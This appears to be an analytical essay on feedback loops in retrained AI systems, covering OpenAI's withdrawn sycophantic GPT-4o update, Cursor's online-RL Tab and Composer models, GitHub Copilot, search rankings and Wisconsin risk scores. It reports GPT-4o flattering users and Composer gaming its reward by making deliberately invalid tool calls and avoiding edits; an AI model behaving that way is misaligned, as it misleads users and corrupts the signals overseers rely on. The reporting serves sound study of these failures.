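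The record itself can't confirm this, because Shukla and colleagues describe only one turn of the loop. Estimating a pole takes at least two successive changes, and far more when the measurements are noisy. For a pole *p*, the standard error after *n* updates is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p^2}{n}}.$$

If the pole is −0.8 and the model is updated once a quarter, estimating the pole with a standard error of 0.13 takes twenty updates, or five years. The swings in a loop with a pole of −1.1 would take almost two years to double. The ratings are also sparse. If complaints about routing fell from 26 to 13 in the next quarter, the difference would be only about two standard errors. The loop may also have no fixed pole to estimate, since the engineers can choose a different component, model and set of examples each time.

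### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete the next day, a Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

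OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well on a mixture of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

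OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy and didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' approval. Flattery can raise approval without improving an answer, so a sycophantic model could score well on both the training signal and the user test.

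The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was a single bad update. OpenAI describes one release and one withdrawal, whereas an oscillation would have required repeated reversals. A runaway would have required ratings of the sycophantic model to make its successor even more sycophantic. OpenAI doesn't report training on the ratings from the few days that version was deployed, and it normally updates the model much more slowly, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

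However, an automatic version of the same process could have oscillated. Suppose a pipeline releases any model that wins the user test and withdraws any model that later fails a broader check. After each withdrawal, the user test would still favour the rejected update, so the pipeline would release it again. OpenAI instead decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user tests look good.

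### Coding assistants that learn from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how it did so in 2025 with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a version, records which suggestions programmers accept, and uses those records for the next training step. This cycle takes one and a half to two hours and repeats continuously, without waiting for a monitor to report drift.

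In a simplified version of the reward, Tab earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If a programmer would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so Tab should make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Tab had mainly stopped making suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

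Like the lender's model, Tab selects its own data, because programmers can't accept or reject a suggestion it withholds. The training method reduces this problem by letting the model act partly at random, so it occasionally shows a suggestion it would usually withhold. But these trials become rare as the model grows more certain. If Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability π, the average push on the log-odds of showing it is proportional to

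$$\pi(1-\pi)(p-0.25).$$

The push is about 25 times weaker at π = 0.01 than at π = 0.5, so Tab would be slow to adjust if programmers started to want something it had learned to withhold.

By 2026, Cursor had applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

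Composer also learned ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second case is closer to a runaway. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for a clarifying question, and it began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed it back towards editing, and Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates "decrease precipitously" if left unchecked. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

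The decline in the editing rate had no natural stopping point before zero, so "runaway" is a fair description. That doesn't mean the response coefficient was above 1, as it was in the video example. Under the formula for Tab's training, a constant incentive against editing makes the editing rate fall slowly at first, fastest at around 50 percent, and slowly again near zero. The rate can therefore fall steeply even if users behave exactly as before. To distinguish this from a response coefficient above 1, Cursor would have to measure whether users' reactions to a given edit changed as edits became rarer.

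Composer's loop has little label delay, because most users respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from earlier versions would make the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, the same overshoot that late outcomes cause in the affine model. They also expect future tasks to run for hours before a user reacts. If reactions took ten hours and Cursor still released a version every five hours, the newest complete outcomes would come from a model two deployments old. In the affine model with *b* = −1.5, that delay cuts the largest stable step from 0.8 to 0.53.

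GitHub updates the model behind a similar feature of its Copilot assistant less often. It trained the first custom version on editing sessions recorded by volunteers inside the company, then refined later ones with reinforcement learning. In tests against the model then in use, the April 2025 release showed suggestions 17.9 percent more often, the May release 18.8 percent less often and the November release 24.5 percent less often. One change of direction in three releases isn't sustained oscillation, and the acceptance rate rose every time. Some developers had also asked for fewer suggestions and others for more.

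The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that from 24 April 2026 GitHub trains on prompts, outputs and feedback from users on its individual plans unless they opt out. This may strengthen GitHub's existing feedback loop, because Copilot's earlier suggestions can shape the code that later models learn from.

### How strongly predictions move outcomes

None of these companies has published a response coefficient. Two field studies measured the effect of a deployed ranking or risk label more directly.

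Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested how much the order of search results affects clicks. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that rearranged results at random, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months, almost all on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to the original top result fell from 43 to 24 percent. Moving that result to third place reduced its clicks by more than half.

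Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so each of the tested orders was close to performatively stable. A search engine that retrained on its clicks without correcting for position would therefore tend to confirm the order it had already chosen. Google's order had some merit, since its top result got more clicks in first place than other results did there. An engine can make that comparison only by deliberately swapping results, and users may object. An experiment on Bing during the European Commission's case against Google ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

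The study establishes that the effect is large and self-fulfilling, but it doesn't give a value for *b*, because a predicted click rate affects clicks only through the order of the results. Raising the prediction does nothing until the result overtakes its neighbour, and then clicks jump. A 19-point jump gives a ratio of 19 if it took a one-point rise in the prediction, but 0.5 if it took a 38-point rise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that rearranging one page doesn't affect a user's later searches, so they measured the immediate response, not any gradual change in trust.

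Wisconsin schools use a model that predicts each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. Pupils labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labelled moderate-risk. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect.

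Farina and Perdomo cite both studies to argue that the usual assumption of a weak, smooth response is false in practice. The search experiment supports this claim well. The Wisconsin estimate also suggests a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off, but it is too uncertain to establish one. Even an exact estimate would measure only the jump for pupils near the cut-off, not a response coefficient for the whole range of scores.

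The Wisconsin model also shows how slow a retraining loop can be. The state trains new models every school year, but it has to wait until pupils reach the end of high school to know their outcomes. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on the cohorts of 2011–12 to 2015–16, so its most recent outcomes came from a cohort five years earlier.

An invented example shows how such a delay could hide oscillation. Suppose a group of pupils has a graduation rate of 76 percent when labelled moderate-risk and 80.8 percent when labelled high-risk, and the state gives the high-risk label to any group with a predicted rate below 78.5 percent. The first model predicts 76 percent, so the group gets the high-risk label and more of its pupils graduate. The state sees the first of these results five years later, and the prediction rises above the cut-off only when three of the five cohorts in the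 training data have the higher rate. The group therefore keeps the high-risk label for seven years, loses it for seven, and then gets it back. The real system began in 2012 and the study's data end in 2021, so the data would not cover one full 14-year cycle.

### The missing record of an oscillation

None of these accounts documents a sustained oscillation, but none describes a drift monitor that starts retraining automatically either, so they are weak evidence about that kind of loop.

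| System | What starts an update | Time between updates | Published record of successive updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVInfo | Engineers' review of ratings | At least three months | One update |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI's decision to release | Two to three months | One release and its withdrawal |
| Cursor Tab | The next batch of live data | Up to two hours | One comparison of old and new |
| Cursor Composer | The next batch of live data | About five hours | A chart of the editing rate |
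| GitHub Copilot edit suggestions | GitHub's decision to release | One to six months | Three comparisons |
| Wisconsin risk scores | The start of a school year | One year | Outcomes for four cohorts |

One possible reason is that the conditions for oscillation are rare. The affine model predicts oscillation only when predictions are strongly self-defeating, or when delayed outcomes cause the service to correct the same error twice. The router has almost no influence on its target, search rankings are self-fulfilling, and the estimated effect in Wisconsin is small and uncertain. Oscillation would probably be more likely in a navigation service than in any of these systems.

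Human approval is another plausible reason why sustained oscillations are rarely seen. OpenAI's staff withdrew a model after one weekend, and Cursor's changed a reward once they saw the editing rate fall. Intervening this early usually prevents a sustained oscillation, even if the loop would have produced one on its own. These cases are good evidence for the value of supervision but provide little evidence about whether the automatic part of the loop is stable.

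NVIDIA, OpenAI and Wisconsin may have reported no oscillation because their loops are slow and they have made too few comparable updates to reveal a pattern. That can't explain the lack of reports from Cursor, which can release more than thirty versions of Composer in a week. For Cursor, the theory predicts no oscillation because each release follows a gradient step, which is normally much smaller than a full refit, and the outcomes arrive before the next release. Cursor's experience is consistent with that prediction, but the company hasn't published the step sizes or user responses needed to test it.

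Oscillations may also occur without anyone recording or publishing them. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources and found that automated monitoring solutions were scarce and practitioners' difficulties were often overlooked. Companies mostly publish comparisons of one new model with one old one, which can't reveal an oscillation. They also have little reason to describe a fault their users never noticed.

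This last explanation is the hardest to rule out, because if it were true, the published record would look just as it does now. An operator could check it by logging each release, its cause, and the direction and size of the change in predictions. If every change were equally likely to go up or down, five reversals in a row would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Observing five reversals requires six successive changes. GitHub has published three, and at its 2025 pace it would need two years to collect six.
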